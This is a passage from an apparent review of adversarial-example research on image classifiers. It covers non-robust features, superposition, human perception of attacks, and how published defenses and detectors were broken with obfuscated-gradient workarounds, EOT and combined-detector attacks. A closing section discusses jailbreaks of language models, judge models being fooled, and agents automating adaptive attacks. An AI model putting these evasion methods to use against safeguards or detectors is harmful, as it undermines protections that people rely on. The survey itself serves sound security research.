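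In one version, they picked the target classes at random. In the other, they shifted every class to the next one on the list, so that every training image labeled "cat" was a picture of a bird. The network trained on the second version classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, and a network that had learned from visible shapes would have called birds cats and got almost every image wrong. With random targets, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine groups of animals, accuracy was 64.4% with shifted targets, 87.9% with random targets and 96.6% with the original data.

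In the shifted version, only the faint alteration connected the training images with cats. If the alteration had merely exploited a quirk of the first network, the second network would have learned nothing about real cats from it. The second network succeeded, so the alteration must contain something that people don't notice or need but that is also found in real photographs of cats.

A control supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues also made the shifted images by attacking an adversarially trained network, which relies less on fragile patterns. A new network trained on those images got only 5.8% of test images right and gave 65.5% of them the shifted label, so it had mostly learned to match visible shapes to the shifted labels, such as calling birds cats. A network trained on images from the ordinary network gave the shifted label to just 16.2% of test images. It had learned more from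 the invisible patterns than from the visible shapes, even though both were predictive during training.

They also tried to remove fragile patterns from the training data. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a network with 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original photographs. The training method was the same, so part of the vulnerability comes from the data. At a budget of 0.5, however, the new network's robust accuracy was only 21.9%, against 70.9% for the adversarially trained network used to make the images.

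The random-target result is weaker evidence than the shifted one. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the random-target images using only ten provably robust features, and it classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly. Visible shapes are initially unrelated to the random labels, so even a slight nudge toward the target class makes them a little informative. With shifted labels, the shapes consistently indicate the old class, and a small nudge can't reverse that. Goh's classifier scored only 6.8% on the shifted version, below chance, and he accepts that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy there.

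Another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the second network might be reconstructing the first from its outputs. Ilyas and colleagues respond that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be copying the first one's weights. They add that copying the first one's features would fit their claim, because those features work on real photographs.

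### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

Some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, modified PGD to find changes that fool one network and no others. Each step lowers the loss for the target class on the attacked network and the average loss for the true class on ten other networks trained for the same task. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these attacks succeeded on the attacked network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD at 99.6%. But only 0.8% transferred to a newly trained network not used in the search, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

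Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these examples. The table shows how often the new network gave ordinary test images their correct label and how often the shifted one.

| Source of the altered training images | Correct label | Shifted label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ilyas and colleagues, PGD on an ordinary network (ℓ2, 0.5) | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, PGD on an adversarially trained network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
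| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD (ℓ∞, 8/255) | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack (ℓ∞, 8/255) | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD (ℓ2, 2.5) | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack (ℓ2, 2.5) | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The non-transferring examples taught the new network almost nothing about the true classes, so they must exploit peculiarities of one trained network, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls "adversarial bugs". Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD gave lower accuracy than the original, so the strength of the effect depends on the set-up.

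Nakkiran also constructed a task that he argues has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. After a deep network trained on 10,000 such images had fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data. It lost its robustness by memorizing wrong labels, which fits Bubeck and Sellke's result that a model needs many more parameters to fit noise smoothly.

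Nakkiran considers Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature vacuous because, for any robust feature, one can invent a fragile one that agrees with it on all real data. By that definition, every dataset has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues had already conceded that their definition doesn't fully capture the idea, and they base their argument on their experiments. They reply to Nakkiran that they claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that repairing the quirks of individual networks therefore won't be enough.

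I find that defense persuasive, and it matters in practice because attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on shifted images made with one network, and that network's attacks transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from the images. Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they don't transfer and networks don't learn from them. Black-box attackers depend on transfer, so patterns shared across networks matter more to them than the quirks of one network.

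### Features that share storage

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the data. Other researchers attribute them to superposition, in which a layer of the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property the network represents, such as whether an image contains a dog. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard model, in which each feature has a direction in the layer, and the layer's activity is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

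A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles, so if it stores 100 features, some must overlap. With $a_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ for its direction, scaled to length 1, reading off feature $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The total interference from other features usually stays small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 1 to the target's reading. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic in their argument about pixels.

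Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when each one is rarely active, so Gorton and Lewis varied how often features were active across 30 networks. Networks with rarer features stored more of them per dimension and were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip where features were stored in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. Making features rarer also changes the test data, which complicates the comparison, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller than it is.

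Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real image classifier, so they compared versions of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, that had undergone adversarial training with different budgets. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of an ordinary network, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones. These findings fit the theory, but they don't show that superposition makes real classifiers vulnerable, because the experiment varied robustness and measured superposition only through a proxy.

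Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition more directly by changing the width of a layer. In a toy task, they made a linear network sort inputs into $k$ classes after passing them through a layer with $m$ dimensions. When $m$ equaled $k$, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When they held $m$ fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily.

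The overlaps also predicted what the attacks would look like. If $W_e$ is the matrix that maps the input into the narrow layer and $w_j$ is the direction from which the network reads class $j$, the best attack from class $j$ to class $k$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

The changes PGD found pointed almost exactly in this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The theory also accounted for how often attacks transferred between separately trained networks. When features occurred independently in the training data, the networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. This rose to 98% when the data strongly determined which features occurred together and the arrangements were nearly identical.

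Stevinson and colleagues next inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, classifiers that process an image as a sequence of patches. They tested how well the overlaps between class directions predicted each attack's effect on the classes not involved in it. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer but only 0.16 with ten dimensions, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between class directions explains little about those attacks, though features in earlier layers may still overlap. The two-dimensional layer also reduced clean accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%, so that model is not typical of classifiers in general. Without any narrow layer, heavy weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude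 that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition, though it should if superposition were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability in general. They estimated the number of features in use from how evenly activity was spread across a sparse autoencoder. On simple tasks with large networks, adversarial training increased this number while making the networks more robust, but it reduced the number on harder tasks or in smaller networks.

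*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop the non-robust features described in earlier work, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. In its experiments, adversarially trained models dropped more features, and the dropped ones had caused more interference on average. If so, lower superposition could be a by-product of robust training, and finding it in robust networks doesn't establish that superposition caused the original vulnerability.

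### Whether people respond to the same changes

Adversarial changes can have some effect on people, even though Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features incomprehensible to humans. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) tested people who had limited time to view images altered by an attack on convolutional networks. When the true class was not among the possible answers, the alteration biased people toward the attacker's target class. When it was, their average accuracy was significantly lower on altered images than on clean ones.

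To test whether the perturbation had simply made the images harder to see, the experimenters flipped it before adding it, which preserved its statistics but broke its alignment with the picture. They concluded that the direction of the change, combined with the particular image, matters to human vision. The finding applies to viewers under time pressure, and people may still recognize the original object when they have longer to look.

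*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) tested whether people can work out how a machine classified an image. In one experiment, the attack changed only 2% of a photograph's pixels, near the border. There, 87% of participants identified the machine's answers at above-chance rates, and agreement with the machine was above chance for every image. These figures are the shares of participants and images that scored above chance, not how often participants were right. Participants were also guessing the machine's answer rather than classifying the image themselves, so the result shows that some attacks contain information people can interpret, but not that the attacks fool people.

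### Whether robust classifiers agree with people

Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns, so one might expect it to bring the network's judgments closer to human ones. Earlier work by Golan and colleagues on small images gave this some support, since people tended to side with a robust model when it disagreed with a non-robust one about an image.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers by searching for images on which two of them confidently disagreed. For example, one might label an image a lion while the other labeled it a race car. The search adjusted the inputs of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the images contained object-like forms. There were six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes, and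 the search produced three images for each combination, or 1,008 in total. Sixty participants chose between the two labels, and ten people judged each image.

Each classifier agreed with participants on 48.6 to 51.3% of the judgments about images designed to target it. The majority vote of the other nine participants predicted a participant's choice 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. Even when participants said they were certain, the classifiers agreed with them only 48.0 to 52.6% of the time.

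The average agreement of about 50% follows from the design, so it is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it appears. The two classifiers in each comparison always gave opposite answers, so every human choice agreed with exactly one of them, and their average agreement had to be 50% however good or bad they were. One classifier could still have beaten the others. In simulations in which people's choices followed one model's predictions, that model scored 85.5 to 87.9%, which would have left the other three with an average of about 38%. No classifier came close to such a lead, so none of the four matches human categories well on these images. But their equal scores don't measure how far the four are from human judgments.

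Comparing participants with 17 other robust classifiers avoids this problem, because those classifiers played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, and the highest rate for any one classifier was 73.2%. Participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's robust accuracy and its agreement with people, although 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

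The gap of 14 percentage points applies to images chosen to make robust classifiers disagree, and the 17 models may share some weaknesses with the four that the search targeted. Nobody can run the same search against an individual person's vision, so people had an advantage. The gap could be much smaller on ordinary photographs.

Adversarial training here aimed to keep answers stable within an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 around natural images. The generated images lie outside those regions, where the training objective does not directly specify the correct label, so these results do not show that it failed at that task.

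## Repeated tests of published defenses and detectors

A claim about robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attacks used to test it. Since 2016, overlapping groups of security researchers have designed an attack for each of a series of published defenses and measured how much of the claimed robustness remained, which was usually very little. Most of these defenses had made adversarial examples harder for standard attacks to find without making them rarer.

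### How a defense can hide the gradient

A defense can remove the gradient that PGD follows without correcting any of the classifier's errors. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 17, leaving 16 brightness levels, before passing the image to the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel value almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the defender measures a robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy.

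The classifier is about as vulnerable with rounding as without it. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels can make 8 out of every 17 possible values round up instead of down, and each then jumps by 17 levels. For an even mix of pixel values, the average change after rounding is 8/17 × 17 = 8 levels, the same as without the defense. In the earlier example of a linear panda classifier, the aligned change would still move the score by about 4.7.

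In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses that leave the attacker without a useful gradient. They describe three forms of obfuscation and a way around each.

Rounding is an example of a shattered gradient, one that is missing or wrong because some step in the defense has no usable slope. If that step, $g$, changes the image only slightly, the attacker can run it as normal when computing the classifier's output, but pretend during backpropagation that it left the image unchanged. With $f$ for the classifier behind it and $\hat{x}$ for the current image, this gives

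$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In the rounding example, the attacker computes the gradient at the rounded image and uses it to change the unrounded one. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it still makes progress. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. They found that also removing $g$ from the forward computation made the attack far weaker or useless against some defenses.

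Stochastic gradients come from defenses that alter the image or the network at random each time. A gradient computed from one random draw shows how to fool the classifier under that draw, which may not help under the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws $t_i$ of the random transformation, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT):

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

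Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defense processes the image in a long loop. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps together, so 100 steps with a slope of 0.8 each shrink the gradient by a factor of about five billion, and 100 steps with a slope of 1.25 enlarge it by about the same factor. One remedy is to search only among images the loop $g$ would leave unchanged. If a function $h$ produces such images from a list of numbers $z$, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, the attacker can adjust $z$ and skip the loop during backpropagation.

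Athalye and colleagues also list checks for whether an attack has failed for lack of a useful gradient. A one-step attack should not outperform PGD, and a black-box attack should not outperform a white-box one, because the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can. Random guessing within the budget should not find errors that PGD misses. A larger budget should increase the success rate, and an unlimited one should bring it to 100%. Failing any of these checks means the reported robust accuracy is too high, though passing them all doesn't prove that the gradient is useful.

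### From distillation to thirteen defenses

Defensive distillation was an early defense that failed in this way. A classifier converts its scores $z_i$, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which here includes a "temperature" $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In defensive distillation, the defender trains one network at a high temperature $T$, trains a second at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities, and then uses the second at a temperature of 1. Because training divides the logits by $T$, the second network learns to make them about $T$ times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of a digit classifier's logits summed to 482 on average at $T = 100$, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

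Logits this large make the probabilities almost constant under small changes to the image. If the top class leads the runner-up by 5, the runner-up has a probability of about 0.7%, and small changes to the image shift it measurably. If the lead is 500, that probability is about $10^{-217}$, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, so the computed slope of the probability is also zero.

The original tests used an attack that changes a few pixels, chosen by their effect on the logits. It treats every change in a logit as equally important, even one that has no effect on the probabilities. The larger logits in distilled networks made this flaw much worse, and the attack's success rate fell to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner used the slope of the probabilities instead, and divided the logits by $T$ first so that the slope would not vanish. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified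 attack produced the attacker's chosen label on 96.4% of images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images. The comparison is not quite fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but there is no sign that distillation added any security.

In the next large test, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical proof of robustness. The team found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and its attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, under the threat model in each paper. The table gives results for three of them at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

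| Defense | Data | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In the designers' own tests with adversarial training added, accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another model, which suggested that the white-box attack was weak. The adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which had not prepared the model for a stronger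 one.

The paper that proposed random resizing dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT), an attack of this kind, reduced the defense's accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten tries.

The two defenses that did not hide their gradients were adversarial training, which has held up best, and a variant of it. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy claimed for either.

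Designers responded by testing their defenses with their own adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. All but one of the design teams replied when contacted, and every team that replied accepted that the attacks worked.

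The original adaptive tests failed for several reasons. Many designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Others chose a loss that measured the attack's success poorly. For example, an attack might maximize the change in a network's internal activity, but that activity can change a great deal while the label stays the same. Even a perfect search for the highest loss could then miss misclassified inputs.

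One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to hide its gradient. It keeps the $k$ largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which values survive and make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues sometimes got better results from black-box attacks when a loss was hard to differentiate.

Their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only known techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They chose the thirteen before attacking them and reported every result, so they did not cherry-pick their perfect record. But they picked defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the sample can't show what share of all published defenses would fail.

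### AutoAttack and its limits

AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks that RobustBench runs, takes the opposite approach. Croce and Hein released it in 2020 with no settings to tune. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), an independent researcher's review of the field, lists its four parts. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the standard loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same if a defense multiplies every logit by 100, as distillation does. The third part looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that needs no gradient.

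In Croce and Hein's tests of more than 50 defended models, accuracy was often more than 10 percentage points lower than originally reported, according to Talluri. AutoAttack therefore catches many of the failures described above. It also made results comparable across papers, which they had not been when each team tuned its own attack. But AutoAttack attacks each model as it stands, while an adaptive attacker can also remove a component that hinders the attack, attack the simplified model, and check whether the results transfer to the real one.

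That was the decisive step against a defense that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). Their classifier makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each, and processes them together. Small classifiers attached to several layers of the network each score every class, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that no layer can dominate by being very confident. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores across the layers, and uses the third-highest result as the class's final score.

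The defense had high clean accuracy and appeared to withstand AutoAttack. When an attacker altered a blank image without limit to make the model classify it as "cat," catlike features appeared, which researchers associate with robust models. This suggested that the gradient was useful and that the model relied on features people recognize.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues first tested the defense's original evaluation. They replaced the model's final layer with one trained so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack should then have succeeded every time, but succeeded only 60% of the time. They also plotted the loss around an image and found many sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when they held the randomness fixed.

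They then trained the defense with its released code and attacked it on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 88.9% on clean images, 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under plain PGD with 500 steps. When Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that version, and transferred the results to the full defense, accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging over the randomness with EOT lowered it to 27.5%. More steps, more random draws and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%, and taking the better of two attacks for each image brought the final figure to 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 47.9% under AutoAttack to 13.6%.

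These figures come from 100 test images, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points between runs, which is small compared with the drop. The test did not cover the larger, adversarially trained versions for which Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported their best results, because they had not released those models. It still shows that AutoAttack can overstate robust accuracy by about 50 percentage points, and that a model whose gradients contain recognizable features is not necessarily robust.

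Attacks can also contain errors. An earlier version of the re-evaluation ran several attacks in sequence, and Fort found that it measured each attack's budget from the previous attack's output, which allowed changes up to ten times too large. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate program that measures the total change and runs the original defense.

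### Purification and automated testing

Purification defenses try to remove an attacker's changes before classification. PixelDefend, for example, uses a model of natural images to replace each input with a similar but more probable image. Its designers thought vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required would make it impractical to attack the purifier and classifier together. Athalye and colleagues avoided these problems by approximating the purifier's gradient.

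Athalye and colleagues only partially broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the closest image that a generator network can produce. They found adversarial digits that the generator itself can produce, which a perfect replacement step would leave unchanged. The actual step often altered them, so a second attack had to approximate its gradient and succeeded only 45% of the time. Much of the remaining robustness therefore came from errors in the replacement step, which a more accurate version would not make.

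Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The defender adds noise to drown out the attacker's change, then uses the model to remove the noise. The randomness and long chain of computation make it easy for designers to overestimate the defense's robustness. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier tests had used faulty gradients and too few random draws, and the apparent robustness collapsed once they corrected both. A separate study, DiffHammer, reached the same conclusion.

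The number of draws matters because an attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly. Suppose each adversarial image survives purification 20% of the time. Testing each image once would give 80% accuracy, but an attacker with ten tries per image would succeed at least once 89% of the time. A defender could stop these images by purifying each one many times and taking a majority vote. But according to Talluri, the corrected attacks of Kassis and colleagues also defeated majority voting.

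Better automation could reduce the work of testing each defense by hand. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could break defenses on their own. According to Talluri's summary, the best agent broke 75% of defenses written as neat exercises but only 13% of those in real research code, while an agent using a stronger model broke 54% and 21%, respectively. These results are evidence that adaptive attacks can be partly automated, though the agents failed against most defenses in real code. They are weak evidence of what newer models can do.

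Other tools check for signs of weakness without running a full attack. Talluri's software includes a score based on how well a network separates the classes internally, which takes about one-thirtieth of the time and ranks models much as AutoAttack does. The score is useful for screening, but its agreement with AutoAttack is weak evidence about defenses on which AutoAttack is wrong. Even adversarial training needs checking. Talluri cites 2025 work showing that TRADES, a popular variant, can produce models with masked gradients under some training settings.

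### Detecting attacks instead of resisting them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. The detectors failed even though they only had to reject attacked images, which sounds much easier than identifying the objects in them.

They considered three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but not its trained weights. Even the unaware attacker did well by using a stronger attack than the designers had used. One detector, which examined the network's internal layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

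An attacker who knows everything can treat the detector as part of the classifier. Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's logit for class $i$ and let $Z_D(x)$ be positive when the detector rejects the image. For a classifier with $N$ classes, Carlini and Wagner added "adversarial" as an extra class:

$$G(x)_{N+1} = \left(Z_D(x) + 1\right)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

The combined model adds a score to the classifier's outputs that is higher than the classifier's top score when the detector rejects an image and lower when it accepts. A standard targeted attack on this model therefore finds images that get the desired label and pass the detector. Two of the detectors, both networks trained to recognize adversarial digits, caught about 98% of attacks by an attacker unaware of them. The combined attack succeeded every time against one, and a direct attack succeeded every time against the other. The average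 ℓ2 change needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.31 and 2.26. Attackers who knew the design but trained their own copy succeeded 98% of the time.

Some detectors relied on quirks of a dataset. One looked for unusual activity in the later principal components, the directions in which natural images vary least. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels of the images are almost always exactly zero, and attacks tended to change them. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 the method found no difference between natural and adversarial images. Another detector estimated how typical an image's internal features were for its class. On CIFAR-10, it rated the adversarial image as more typical than the original 80% of the time. On MNIST, evading it required an ℓ2 change of 3.81, which people could begin to notice. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness against a fully informed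 attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason to doubt detectors. He counts a detector as robust on an image $x$ at distance ε if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of $x$. He proved that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and never rejects any image.

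The classifier works as follows. It receives an image $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have moved up to ε/2 away from $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise it searches all images within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image, $x'$. The search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Whichever image it finds, the triangle inequality gives

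$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector is robust at distance ε and accepted $x'$, so its label for $x'$ must be correct. If ε is an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, for example, the attacker changes each pixel value by up to 4 levels and the search changes it by up to 4 more, so $x'$ is always within 8 levels of the original. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

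The classifier's search is too slow to run. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and each can change by any of nine amounts from −4 to +4, which gives about $10^{2931}$ candidates. The classifier is still useful for checking claims about detectors, because it needs no more training data than the detector did.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector was claimed to reach 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that budget. Another detector was claimed to detect attacks on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. This is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could swap one digit for another. Most of the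 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them.

These claims could still be true despite the theorem, because a slow but very robust classifier might exist. Tramèr thinks this unlikely because results from Schmidt and colleagues suggest that robustness depends more on data than on computing time. The theorem also implies that any limit on robustness that holds for all classifiers at ε holds for all detectors at 2ε. Proofs that robust classifiers take too long to find don't carry over to detectors, because the classifier in Tramèr's construction is too slow to use.

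Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any image that has a differently labeled image within ε/2 of it. If an attacker moves $x$ by up to ε and the detector accepts the result, the midpoint is within ε/2 of both images and must have the same label as both, so the label is correct. The option to reject therefore roughly doubles the perturbation size a defense can withstand. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this well. The best such classifier Tramèr considered had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255.

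Tramèr's theorem covers detectors that judge each image separately. An online service can also compare a user's recent queries. A black-box attacker who relies on the service's answers has to submit many slightly different versions of one image, so the service could detect the pattern and block the account. The attacker could respond by spreading the queries over many accounts or making them look less alike. This monitoring also gives little protection against transfer attacks, which may need only a single query.

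### Why newer systems are harder to test

All the tests above clearly measured whether an attacker could change the label without exceeding the budget. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that research on large language models has lost this clarity. Much of that research concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its developer has tried to prevent. "Harmful" content has no formal definition, and attackers may write whatever they like, so there is no equivalent of an 8/255 budget. Text also can't change by tiny amounts as pixel values can, which makes gradients much less useful. People still find better jailbreaks than automated searches do, so defenders lack a strong standard attack to test against.

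Measuring the results is harder too. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but an attack may fool the judge as well as the model. A defense that uses the same judge to filter its answers would get a perfect score by definition. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment.

One of four answers that Rando and colleagues say a skeptic could give is that the field is finally working on real security. Small pixel changes were always a simplified problem, and researchers could set similar artificial limits for language models but have mostly chosen not to. A skeptic who says this concedes that the problems are harder and explains why. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real danger is valuable even if nobody can measure it exactly, but they want papers that aim at scientific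 understanding to use narrower, well-defined problems.

Rando and colleagues argue that it is difficult to define what a language model must never output, because an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They are replying to a possible objection that jailbreaks are easier to prevent than misclassification, since a language model should never explain how to build a bomb in any context, whereas an image classifier must still output "cat" when it receives a cat.

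The other two answers concern how much security is enough. Companies can combine several imperfect safeguards to make successful attacks rare, and newer models do seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues grant that both have probably reduced ordinary misuse. But they worry about the worst case, because most models still produce harmful content under a determined attack, and outsiders can't check how well secret safeguards work. Which side is right depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. A low failure rate may be acceptable for a spam filter, but not where one failure could be catastrophic.

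Their argument applies only partly to attacks on what a vision-language model perceives. Pixel values still change smoothly, a budget still limits the attacker, and a researcher can check whether the model mistook a red light for a green one without defining harm. But companies still update commercial models without notice, and free-form answers are still difficult to score.

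## Measurements of adversarial training: what it gains, costs and needs

In adversarial training, the defense that has best withstood repeated testing, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct label for each attacked image. Mądry and colleagues expressed the goal as a single formula, which for $n$ training images becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} \; L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i)$$

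Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the change $\delta_i$ to each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, within the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible. The outer minimum represents the defender, who chooses weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over the images. Ordinary training is the special case in which the attacker may change nothing.

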